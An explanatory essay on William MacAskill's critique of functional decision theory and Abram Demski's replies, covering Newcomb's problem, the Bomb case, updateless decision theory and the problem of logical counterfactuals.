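# Abram Demski's replies to William MacAskill's "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory"

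## The critique, the replies and the theories in dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. The usual method is to give every possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it (its utility), weight each number by a probability, and pick the option with the highest total, or expected utility. Most decision theorists accept this method but disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement hardly matters in everyday choices, because the rival theories lead to the same act. It matters when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the outcomes according to the prediction.

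Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a new theory for such cases, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On 13 September 2019, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been working on similar theories for a decade. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied there the same day.

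### How the exchange ran

The researcher Carl Shulman suggested the post as a way to explore, without taking much of anyone's time, why people around LessWrong took FDT very seriously when academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill apologised that the text was sloppier than a philosophy paper he would write, and added that he was not much of a decision theorist. He also warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments, and none of the comments beneath the post appears to be a reply from him.

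MacAskill had, however, already answered Demski once, by revising a draft of the post in response to his comments. Two passages of the published post address points Demski raised, one about predictors who rely on crude clues and the other about what it means for a theory to get the most utility. Demski then posted a short statement of his own view, in place of a longer response he hoped to write, and a rejoinder to one of MacAskill's edits. He also posted his comments on the draft, lightly edited and sorted by section. Some of Demski's replies therefore predate the final text, and MacAskill's last response in the exchange was the revision.

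MacAskill knew of one academic who had discussed FDT in public, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been revised once. Schwarz granted that it made a significant point but criticised its clarity, its handling of the existing literature and its arguments. He separated these complaints from his opinion of the theory, which was harsh. An FDT agent who could escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would refuse, because people who predictably refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz called this insane because the blackmail has already happened and the agent can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admitted that neither side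 could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also thought an agent could get the benefits FDT's defenders claim for it without a new theory of choice. An ordinary agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, so it would refuse.

Eight months after MacAskill's post, the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), which defends FDT. MacAskill had also read a version of that paper, but he aimed his critique at Yudkowsky and Soares.

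### Newcomb's problem and three ways to solve it

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only box B, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

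MacAskill distinguishes the three theories by the probability each one uses to calculate expected utility. In the notation used here, S is a state of the world (for example, box B is full), A is an act, and U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in S.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A, S)

P(S | A) is how likely S is, given that the agent does A. Taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

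Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces P(S | A) with a causal probability, P(S∖A), which reflects what the agent thinks its act can bring about. Philosophers mostly read it as the probability that S would hold if the agent chose A. The act cannot change what is in box B, so whatever probability p the agent gives to the box being full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

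In FDT the probability is P(S†A), MacAskill's own notation for the probability that S would obtain if the algorithm the agent is running were to output A in this situation. FDT differs from CDT in what else changes along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be confident that the other does too, although no signal passes between them, because the behaviour of each depends on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It doesn't include coincidences, such as both calculators being pink, because one would still have been pink if the other's owner had bought a green model.

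The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the second calculator. She has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so if the agent's decision procedure had a different output, her prediction would almost always have been different too. An FDT agent compares a world in which the procedure outputs "one box" and box B is 99% likely to be full with a world in which it outputs "two boxes" and box B is 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the agent takes one box.

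FDT and EDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. Without the lesion the risk is 1%, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. On the simplest version of EDT, the agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion does not compute anything about what the agent will decide, so an FDT agent does not treat it as a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one.

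There is a price. An algorithm that in fact outputs "one box" does so as a matter of logic, so an FDT agent has to consider what would follow from something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had no satisfactory account of how to do that, and said that the gap was FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. In their equations they simply assume a graph, G, that records what depends on what:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

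FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility the agent ends up with, x is what it has observed, P is its probability distribution, and "do" means setting one variable directly and letting the change spread to whatever depends on it. A CDT agent applies this to its physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision function.

The two formulas also differ in where x appears. A CDT agent treats the observation x as fact and drops every possibility that conflicts with it. In the FDT formula, x only identifies which input the function is responding to, and possibilities that conflict with x stay in the sum. MacAskill's P(S†A) does not show this difference. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had a slightly different formal set-up, but he did not expect the difference to matter. It matters a great deal in his dispute with Demski, because Demski's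 defence depends on keeping those possibilities in.

### Updateless decision theory

Demski preferred to argue from an older relative of FDT in which this feature is explicit. Wei Dai described it on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The prior is the set of probabilities that define a decision problem before the agent observes anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, whatever it observes. EDT and CDT agents first update their probabilities on what they observe, then choose the best act.

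Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and Omega is never wrong. An agent whose policy is to pay ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends up with $100 either way. A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads. CDT and EDT agents who have seen heads keep their money, although before Omega made its prediction or tossed the coin, they would gladly have committed to paying.

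An updateless agent still responds to evidence, so the name is slightly unfortunate because it suggests otherwise. In Dai's other worked example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The policy that scores best under the prior is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so the agent's answer depends on the earlier draws. After two reds and a white, the answer is 3/7, which an ordinary Bayesian would also reach by updating.

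Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks one response at a time. Given an observation x, the agent returns the output Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world and P_Y(E) is the probability of E supposing that the agent's algorithm returns Y when given x. Dai soon found a flaw in it, which LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) illustrates with another coin. Somebody shows the agent the result of a toss and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing, though, if a simulation of it that saw the opposite result makes a different choice. Let q be the probability the agent gives to its counterpart's asking for $20. If it treats q as fixed, asking for $20 is worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so whenever q is below one third it settles for $10. The counterpart, reasoning alike, does the same.

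UDT 1.1 removes the flaw by having the agent choose a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

with M(f, E) standing for the probability of history E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, without consulting any observation, and when x arrives it returns f*(x). In the coin example there are four policies. Asking for $20 whatever the coin shows pays $20, asking for $10 whatever it shows pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent always asks for $20. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT in terms of single acts but mention in a footnote that they, too, prefer a version that ranges over policies, and that none of the problems in their paper depends on the difference.

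The hard part of FDT remains in UDT. Dai had to assume a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies P_Y, and he listed the treatment of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. But the calculation is easy in a simple problem where the description already specifies what depends on the agent's policy.

### What each of them held

MacAskill made five objections to FDT. First, it sometimes requires a bizarre choice, as in a case he calls Bomb, where the agent must take a box that visibly contains a live bomb to save $100. Second, FDT agents would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor can rely on cruder evidence (perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two) without running anything like the agent's algorithm. Third, there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, so a tiny physical change could abruptly switch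 FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Fourth, there is no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm, so what an FDT agent should do is indeterminate. Fifth, Yudkowsky and Soares never specify the sense in which FDT gets the most utility, and he thought the claim was implausible on any precise reading.

MacAskill judged these problems fatal to FDT as it stood. He thought somebody might fix the problems with predictors and algorithms with a great deal of work, but he saw little reason to try, because any version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he considered basic. It holds that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of every payoff should take the act with the highest utility. He preferred to keep CDT and apply it to characters and dispositions as well as to acts.

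Demski understood FDT as an umbrella term for the theories MIRI was exploring, left vague partly on purpose, and he did not defend the 2017 paper line by line. He thought UDT illustrated more concretely what was at stake. In UDT, "gets the most utility" means getting the highest expected utility under the prior, and by that standard the choice in Bomb is not bizarre. He did not claim that this settled everything, since the clear version covers only single-player games without uncertainty about mathematics. He conceded that the missing account of counterfactuals was a grave difficulty, and wrote that it would look damning if some other theory could escape it. He did not believe that any could, because CDT and EDT agents that are themselves computations would run into the same problem.

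The umbrella reading has some support in MIRI's own papers. An earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention functional decision theorists who do not fully endorse their equations. But they also advertise "a single simple decision rule", and a 2017 post on MIRI's blog, *New paper*, introduced FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. MacAskill had good reason to read the paper as presenting a definite theory and to complain where it did not. Demski responds to that complaint largely by substituting a better-specified theory, so his argument about Bomb could succeed without vindicating the paper MacAskill criticised.

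## Bomb: whether to take the box with the bomb in it

### The case and the principle behind it

MacAskill's first objection rests on an invented case. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left has a live bomb in it, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

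In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill removes the usual reasons for sticking to a policy that harms the agent. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never have its actions predicted again. Burning therefore can't impress or deter anyone, or benefit the agent later.

CDT and EDT agents both take Right, CDT because the choice cannot remove the bomb and EDT because taking a box with a visible bomb in it is excellent evidence that the agent will burn. On MacAskill's reading, an FDT agent takes Left, because if its algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, the box would be empty and the agent would save $100. MacAskill found this much less plausible than the worst recommendation of either CDT or EDT. Because those two theories agree here, a critic of FDT can appeal to both, whereas in Newcomb's problem the critic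 has to side with CDT against EDT.

The principle at stake is Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent with no uncertainty should simply take the better outcome. MacAskill thought such an agent doesn't need expected utility, because expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty. In Bomb, the agent knows that one box means burning and the other means paying $100. MacAskill foresaw that someone might defend FDT by saying that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about a matter of fact, since the bomb could be a hallucination. He answered that an agent is certain of whatever it counts as evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

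### Demski's answer

Demski accepts that the agent is sure about the bomb but denies that this settles what it should do. MacAskill's description of the case includes the predictor's failure rate, which also gives the odds of facing the bomb at all. Agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb and keep their $100, while agents who would take Right almost always have to pay. CDT and EDT agents therefore get Bomb wrong if theories are judged by expected utility under the prior, a standard Demski calls prior-optimality.

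Demski compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and decides that the bet was irrational. The bet was still a good one, even though the gambler now knows how the dice fell.

Demski thought the two sides meant different things by "decision problem". Suppose MacAskill had left out the predictor and described only a box that kills and a box that costs $100. CDT and EDT agents would treat the problem as unchanged. An FDT agent would treat it as radically different, because no policy could then keep the bomb out of the box.

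He also argued that the case for Left needs no exotic counterfactuals. In Leonard Savage's framework, a standard model of choice under uncertainty, an act gives an outcome for each possible state of the world, and the agent weights the outcomes by the probabilities of the states. Demski said this framework favours Left if the model includes the predictor. Without her, the agent faces only a choice between certainly burning and certainly paying. He did not write out the calculation, so the table and sums that follow are a reconstruction. They assume that the simulation saw the same bomb and note as the agent, and they use B for the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad as burning.

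| Response to seeing the bomb | Predictor right (1 − 10⁻²⁴) | Predictor wrong (10⁻²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | −B |
| Take Right | −$100 | $0 |

The last cell is $0 because a predictor who wrongly expects Left leaves the Left box empty, so the agent can take it for free.

The arithmetic is ordinary, but the result depends on which states are used. A CDT agent standing in front of the boxes would use "bomb in Left" and "Left empty" instead. Its choice affects neither, so it does best to pay to take Right in the first state and to take Left in the second, however likely each state is. Savage's framework does not determine which set of states to use. Demski is right that the calculation contains no logical counterfactual. But it assumes that the predictor would have been just as accurate if the agent had had a different policy, and this assumption serves much the same purpose. Demski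 defends it on the grounds that MacAskill stipulated it.

Demski mainly wanted to show that taking Left is optimal by a coherent standard, even to readers who reject that standard, and the table supports this claim.

### Constructions

Demski recognized that this might look like dodging the question, since MacAskill asked about an agent who has already seen the bomb and Demski evaluated the agent by the odds that held before it saw anything. He justified this by arguing that you should not pose a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way to get agents into it predictably. He called this the construction, and he wanted to judge agents by how well they deal with all of it. In Bomb, the construction is to simulate the agent, fill the boxes according to the prediction (with a very rare mistake), and let the agent choose.

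Demski argued that some decision problems become inconsistent when certain agents face them, and pointed to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers an acquaintance's questions about FDT. Bomb would become inconsistent if the predictor never made mistakes. An agent who takes Left on seeing the bomb could then never see it, because its simulation would have taken Left and the predictor would have put no bomb there. Demski thought this could be a point in a decision theory's favour, since the agent has made the bad situation impossible. With MacAskill's failure rate, the situation is possible but very unlikely. Demski admitted that he had made the point about inconsistent problems hastily, and suspected that much of the disagreement might turn out to be about it.

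The rule seems reasonable, but Bomb does not fully satisfy it. A commenter on Heighn's 2025 defence of the theory, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, imagined an agent who always does the opposite of what the note predicts. If the note is honest, the predictor is wrong about this agent every time. So no version of Bomb can have both an honest note and a tiny failure rate for every possible agent. Applying the failure rate only to agents who don't do this avoids the problem. More importantly, MacAskill never says what the simulated agent saw.

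### What the simulation saw

A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed this ambiguity in 2019. Suppose the simulation saw an empty Left box. It would take Left, since that costs nothing. The predictor would then almost always leave Left empty, whatever the agent would do if it saw a bomb. An agent who sees a bomb must be facing the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion, and can do nothing to make that mistake less likely. A policy of taking Right in that event has an expected cost of $100 × 10⁻²⁴, or $10⁻²², while a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of B × 10⁻²⁴. So a UDT agent takes Right, as MacAskill thinks it should.

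Now suppose the simulation saw the bomb. MacAskill's argument depends on this version, because he says that the simulation would have output "Left" if the agent's algorithm did. By the table, a policy of Left has an expected cost of B × 10⁻²⁴ and a policy of Right costs almost exactly $100, so Left is better only if B is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If burning is as bad as losing $10 billion, a policy of Left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁴.

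Demski argues mostly from the odds, but the odds alone don't settle which box to take. By his own standard, an agent should take Right if it considers burning worse than losing $10²⁶, or if it would not accept any chance of burning for any amount of money. His verdict therefore depends on a limit to how bad burning is. Most people probably accept such a limit in practice, since they cross roads for small gains at far worse odds. MacAskill does not object on these grounds.

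Doubts about the predictor make a much bigger difference. Another commenter said that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have witnessed such a rare mistake. Let d be the probability that she puts a bomb in Left no matter what she predicts. A policy of taking Left then costs about d × B. With B at $10 billion, this is worse than paying if d is above one in a hundred million. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a dead stranger's methods, so a UDT agent in anything like the real world should pay. MacAskill's stipulations exclude this kind of doubt, but it may still affect readers' intuitions.

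A third commenter thought the case relied on a familiar bias about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse $100 to press a button that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and that refusal has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, optionally, raising the failure rate. With a failure rate of e, a policy of Left costs $1,000 × e on average and Right costs $100 × (1 − e), so Left is better whenever e is below 1 in 11. At 1 in 100, Left costs $10 on average and Right costs $99.

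This is a better test than Bomb because it removes the horror and the absurdly small probability, while Guaranteed Payoffs still applies. An agent who sees the fine in Left knows that it will lose $1,000 by taking Left or $100 by taking Right, and UDT still requires it to take Left. Some of the force of MacAskill's example surely comes from the burning. But if someone still finds the choice bizarre when the penalty is a fine, none of these calculations can answer their objection.

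### Paying up after a loss

The gambler comparison has a weakness because, unlike a gambler who has lost, the agent in Bomb still has a choice after seeing its bad luck. It can save itself for $100, so it is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying.

Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, described a bet of this kind in the comments on MacAskill's post. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin toss. If the agent calls the toss correctly, it can demand $2. If it calls wrongly, it can pay $1 or back out. The predictor pays the $2 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. Agents who pay their losses gain $0.50 on average, because they win $2 half of the time and lose $1 the other half, while agents who back out average $0. Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who has lost to back out, because the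 agent is then certain that paying will leave it $1 poorer. Vaniver wrote that the principle "prevents you from cooperating with yourself across empirical branches in the world".

Vaniver's bet avoids the flaw in the gambler example, since the agent decides after it has lost. It also shows that the dispute depends little on the tiny probability in Bomb. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, sided with Demski and said that FDT performs badly only if one evaluates it after conditioning on a highly improbable event. That is true of Bomb, but half of all agents who take Vaniver's bet lose it. In the version with the $1,000 fine, a failure rate of 1 in 20 means that one in twenty agents who would take Left has to pay. If Demski's standard is right, it is right in these cases too, so he can't defend it just by saying that the bad situation hardly ever happens.

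The bet shows that following Guaranteed Payoffs has a downside, as other commenters also showed with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case about whether to pay a driver after being rescued. This does not refute the principle, because MacAskill can agree that it is good to be the kind of agent who pays and still hold that paying is the wrong act. Vaniver conceded that moving from considering only what lies downstream of a choice to considering everything needed a justification, and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be.

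### Whether the agent knows that it is real

The commenter who asked what the simulation saw also thought that one version of Bomb succeeds as an objection to UDT, at least as a theory for human beings. If the simulation saw the bomb, an agent who sees the bomb does not know whether it is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will burn it. It should therefore take Right, however unlikely it is to be real, because that is the only case in which it has anything to lose.

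A UDT agent cannot have values like these. Its utility function ranges over possible histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark anyone in it as "me". In effect, the agent has to be altruistic towards its copies. The commenter thought this was fine for an AI, because there is little reason to build one with selfish values. But humans plausibly do have selfish values, and a decision theory for humans should perhaps handle them.

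Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want, before opening their eyes, to make a binding commitment to take Left. If so, the intuition in favour of Right just reflects a failure to make a useful commitment. The first commenter agreed about the commitment but pointed out that the person had not made one, so choosing Right seemed rational given selfish values, unless somebody could show that those values were wrong. The second commenter accepted this and suggested that, after seeing the bomb, the person could adopt UDT with a utility function that counts only copies who had made no commitment and had seen the bomb. That would recommend Right. The first commenter answered that this would make the person selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that they might reasonably want to think for a long time before changing their values like that.

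This objection is narrower than MacAskill's, but I think it is harder for Demski to answer than the appeal to certainty. Maximising expected utility under the prior is a weak standard if the utility function cannot express what the agent wants.

Heighn uses the same uncertainty to defend FDT. MacAskill said that the FDT agent takes Left in full knowledge that it will burn, and Heighn denies that it knows this. Heighn starts with a simpler case. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts you in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. You may take a box that holds $10,000 after heads and a $100 fine after tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what you should do if the coin came up tails is pointless, because you can't tell whether it did. Heighn thinks that MacAskill makes the same mistake about Bomb. The simulation sees whatever the real agent sees, so the agent can't tell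 which of them it is. If it could, the difference might change its decision and spoil the prediction. If it is the simulation, taking Left leads to an empty box and no payment.

If Heighn is right, FDT does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs in Bomb, because the agent is uncertain about its situation. Demski instead accepts that the agent is certain and calls the certainty irrelevant. His defence also covers a version suggested by a commenter on Heighn's post, in which the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of running a simulation, because the odds are the same. Heighn's argument does not cover this version, since an FDT agent would apparently still take Left but would have no particular reason to think that it might be a simulation.

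The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked both defences in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), making two points against Heighn's kind of argument. First, we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows that it is real. This helps only if consciousness doesn't affect the choice, since otherwise the simulation would be a poor guide to what the agent does. Second, decision theory generally assumes self-interest, and a self-interested simulation would not care what happens to the real person. This second point relies on the selfish agent from 2019 and doesn't apply to an agent who cares about its copies.

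Bentham's Bulldog rejects Demski's kind of defence, insisting that the rarity of the case is irrelevant, and offers another case in which the bad outcome isn't rare. In this case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She wakes you only if she predicts that you would. You have now been awake for thirty years and must decide whether to cut off your leg.

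Let W be the value of waking up and L the value of the leg. Under the prior, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is better if waking up is worth even slightly more than the leg, so a UDT agent cuts. In Bomb, an agent with the recommended policy almost never has to carry out the dreadful part, but here it has to do so 99.9% of the time, thirty years after receiving the whole benefit.

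## Whether FDT gives definite answers

Demski defends taking Left in Bomb using probabilities that MacAskill stipulated, so his defence needs no theory of logical counterfactuals, but most of FDT's other verdicts do need one. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a computation had a different output. MacAskill objected that nobody had explained how to evaluate such claims, and Demski largely agreed.

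### Supposing that a computation came out differently

The decision theory researcher Jessica Taylor uses the example of a robot to explain the problem in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. The robot learns that its source code is a program called A. It takes action X, although it felt at the time that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. If the robot really could have taken Y, there is a possible world in which A outputs Y when given those observations. But A's output for a given input is mathematically fixed, so that world contains a contradiction.

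Philosophers often evaluate a "what if" by looking at the closest world in which the supposition holds. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill applied this approach to Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator example by supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so either mathematics as a whole is radically different in that world or, because anything follows from a contradiction, every mathematical statement is true there. He imagined a world with no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would be comparing its actual choice with that world.

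Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by changing only what their graph connects to the agent's decision and leaving the rest of arithmetic unchanged, but they do not explain how to draw the graph. MacAskill concludes that FDT's implications are completely indeterminate, even in Newcomb's problem, and calls the theory "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

Demski conceded that the difficulty was "so grave as to seem (to me, at present) to be damning", provided that some other approach could avoid it.

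### What logical induction and modal UDT supply

MacAskill also relayed an argument that the probabilities FDT needs cannot exist. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. An agent that knows its own program would therefore have to be certain of the program's output, leaving it no alternative outputs to compare.

Demski thought this had a substantial reply. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the trillionth digit of pi. A method called logical induction assigns probabilities to such facts. It works like a market in which simulated traders bet on mathematical statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and the method sets them so that no trader in a broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of "the trillionth digit of pi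 is 7" can stay near 1/10 until the statement is proved or disproved. Similarly, an agent can know its program and still be unsure what the program will output.

Logical induction provides conditional probabilities, like those EDT uses, rather than logical counterfactuals. For example, a logical inductor can estimate how likely box B is to be full given that the agent's program outputs "one box". Demski said that researchers had so far got only this "logically uncertain evidential conditional" from logical induction, and that it behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general.

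His other evidence came from proof-based UDT, which Soares and Fallenstein describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). The agent receives a description of its own program, A(), and of its environment. It then searches for proofs, for example from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that if A() outputs a policy π, the utility will be u. It adopts the policy with the highest proven utility.

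Modal UDT expresses this idea in provability logic, where □P means that P is provable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the same logic to define programs such as FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. In modal UDT, an action counts as possible if the agent can't prove that it won't take it. A deterministic agent therefore still has a well-defined set of options, even though it will take only one of them. Demski thought this made the idea of logical counterfactuals more credible, though he found it awkward to call modal UDT a version of FDT because it doesn't use Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs.

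But well-defined options don't guarantee sensible comparisons. Suppose a proof-based agent can take $5 or $10, and let S be the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of S first, it takes the $5. The "if" clause of S is then false, which makes S true. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove S, so the agent may find the proof and take the $5. Researchers call S a spurious counterfactual. One remedy, the "chicken rule", makes the agent take any action that it proves it will not take. If its axioms are consistent, the agent then never proves that it will not take an action.

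### Whether CDT and EDT avoid the difficulty

Demski's main argument about CDT drew on the view, held by some physicists and philosophers, that the universe is itself a mathematical structure. He found it implausible that CDT agents should be unable to make decisions if this were true. In such a universe, asking what would happen if you raised your arm also means asking what would happen if a mathematical object had a property it lacks.

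A commenter objected that this proves too little. Physicists can often describe the world as a dynamical system, meaning a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. The rule determines what would follow if you suddenly changed the current state, so the counterfactual is well defined even though the change itself breaks the laws of physics. Demski agreed and wrote that he no longer endorsed his argument, because "one has to say more than 'physics is math'".

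The standard treatment of causal models supports the commenter. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that each variable in such a model has an equation that determines its value. To intervene on a variable, you delete its equation and replace the variable with a fixed value in the other equations. In the smoking lesion problem, setting "smokes" to yes or no leaves the lesion unchanged, because the lesion is not downstream of smoking. This doesn't require supposing that a false sum is true. A CDT agent can even know its own program and suppose that its body does something the program did not output.

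So CDT does avoid the problem of definition, at least once somebody supplies the causal model. Demski's condition seems to be met, and his concession weakens the case for FDT more than he expected. The retraction doesn't affect his other arguments, though.

Yudkowsky had pointed out in an earlier paper that CDT, like FDT, takes its graph as given. The usual answer is that statisticians know how to discover causal structure from data, but nobody has a comparable method for logical structure. Demski doubted that the contrast was so sharp. A robot might play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Whenever it changes its move, the copy makes the same change, so the robot would more easily infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and have no influence on each other. Ordinary methods of testing causality do not distinguish logical from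 physical uncertainty, so Demski expected them to produce something like FDT's graph. He admitted that this would be an "unprincipled accident" and not a foundation for FDT. The robot could also discover that it does not control the copy by choosing its moves with a random source that the copy lacks.

His case against EDT is stronger. EDT uses the conditional probability P(S | A), which is normally defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A). If an agent is a computer program and can prove that it will not do A, then P(A) is zero and the formula is undefined. EDT's defenders must either say how EDT handles that case or show that a computable agent can never be in it.

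*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning agents that are part of their own environment, takes the first approach. When such an agent considers an action to which it gives zero probability, it infers that it is in a universe other than the actual one. This makes the comparison well defined, and under this definition mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the result depends on the agent's prior over universes, so EDT avoids the division by zero only by adding an assumption about what impossible actions would mean.

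### Later attempts to define the counterfactuals

Demski also made a betting argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which describes an agent whose causal estimate of an action's value differs from its conditional estimate. A bookmaker can sell the agent a bet and later get it to pay to reverse the bet, so the agent loses money. Demski concluded that the two estimates should be equal, and therefore that causality must include logical correlations. If he is right, a CDT agent's counterfactuals are well defined but wrong. However, the argument covers only actions with nonzero probability, so it does not apply to an action that the agent has proved it will not take.

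Demski wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) that he had felt for about a year that the problem was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. He still thought that counterfactual and conditional estimates should agree in real situations, but no longer thought that an agent should compute one from the other. His reason was the Troll Bridge problem. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge (worth −10) if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10. If it crossed anyway, its reasoning would have to be faulty, so the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of the claim would make the claim true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent therefore refuses to cross, however unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is.

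Demski thought that both ordinary EDT and modal UDT fail here because each treats a supposed action like new information. He wanted counterfactuals that could let an agent keep expecting 10 from crossing even while supposing that it had proved otherwise. The agent would then cross for a good reason, which would block the proof, and its counterfactual and conditional estimates would agree after all.

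Leaving an agent free to adopt any counterfactuals causes a different problem. Demski considered a Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the other if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing. An agent that believes in purely physical causation takes one box, perhaps as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that two boxes would have paid $11. However often it repeats the experiment, it sees no evidence against this, because it never observes the result of the choice it didn't make. Demski therefore wanted extra constraints on counterfactuals but had not worked them out. MIRI (2021) announced his post in its newsletter, along with Alex Mennen's critique of one of the post's core arguments.

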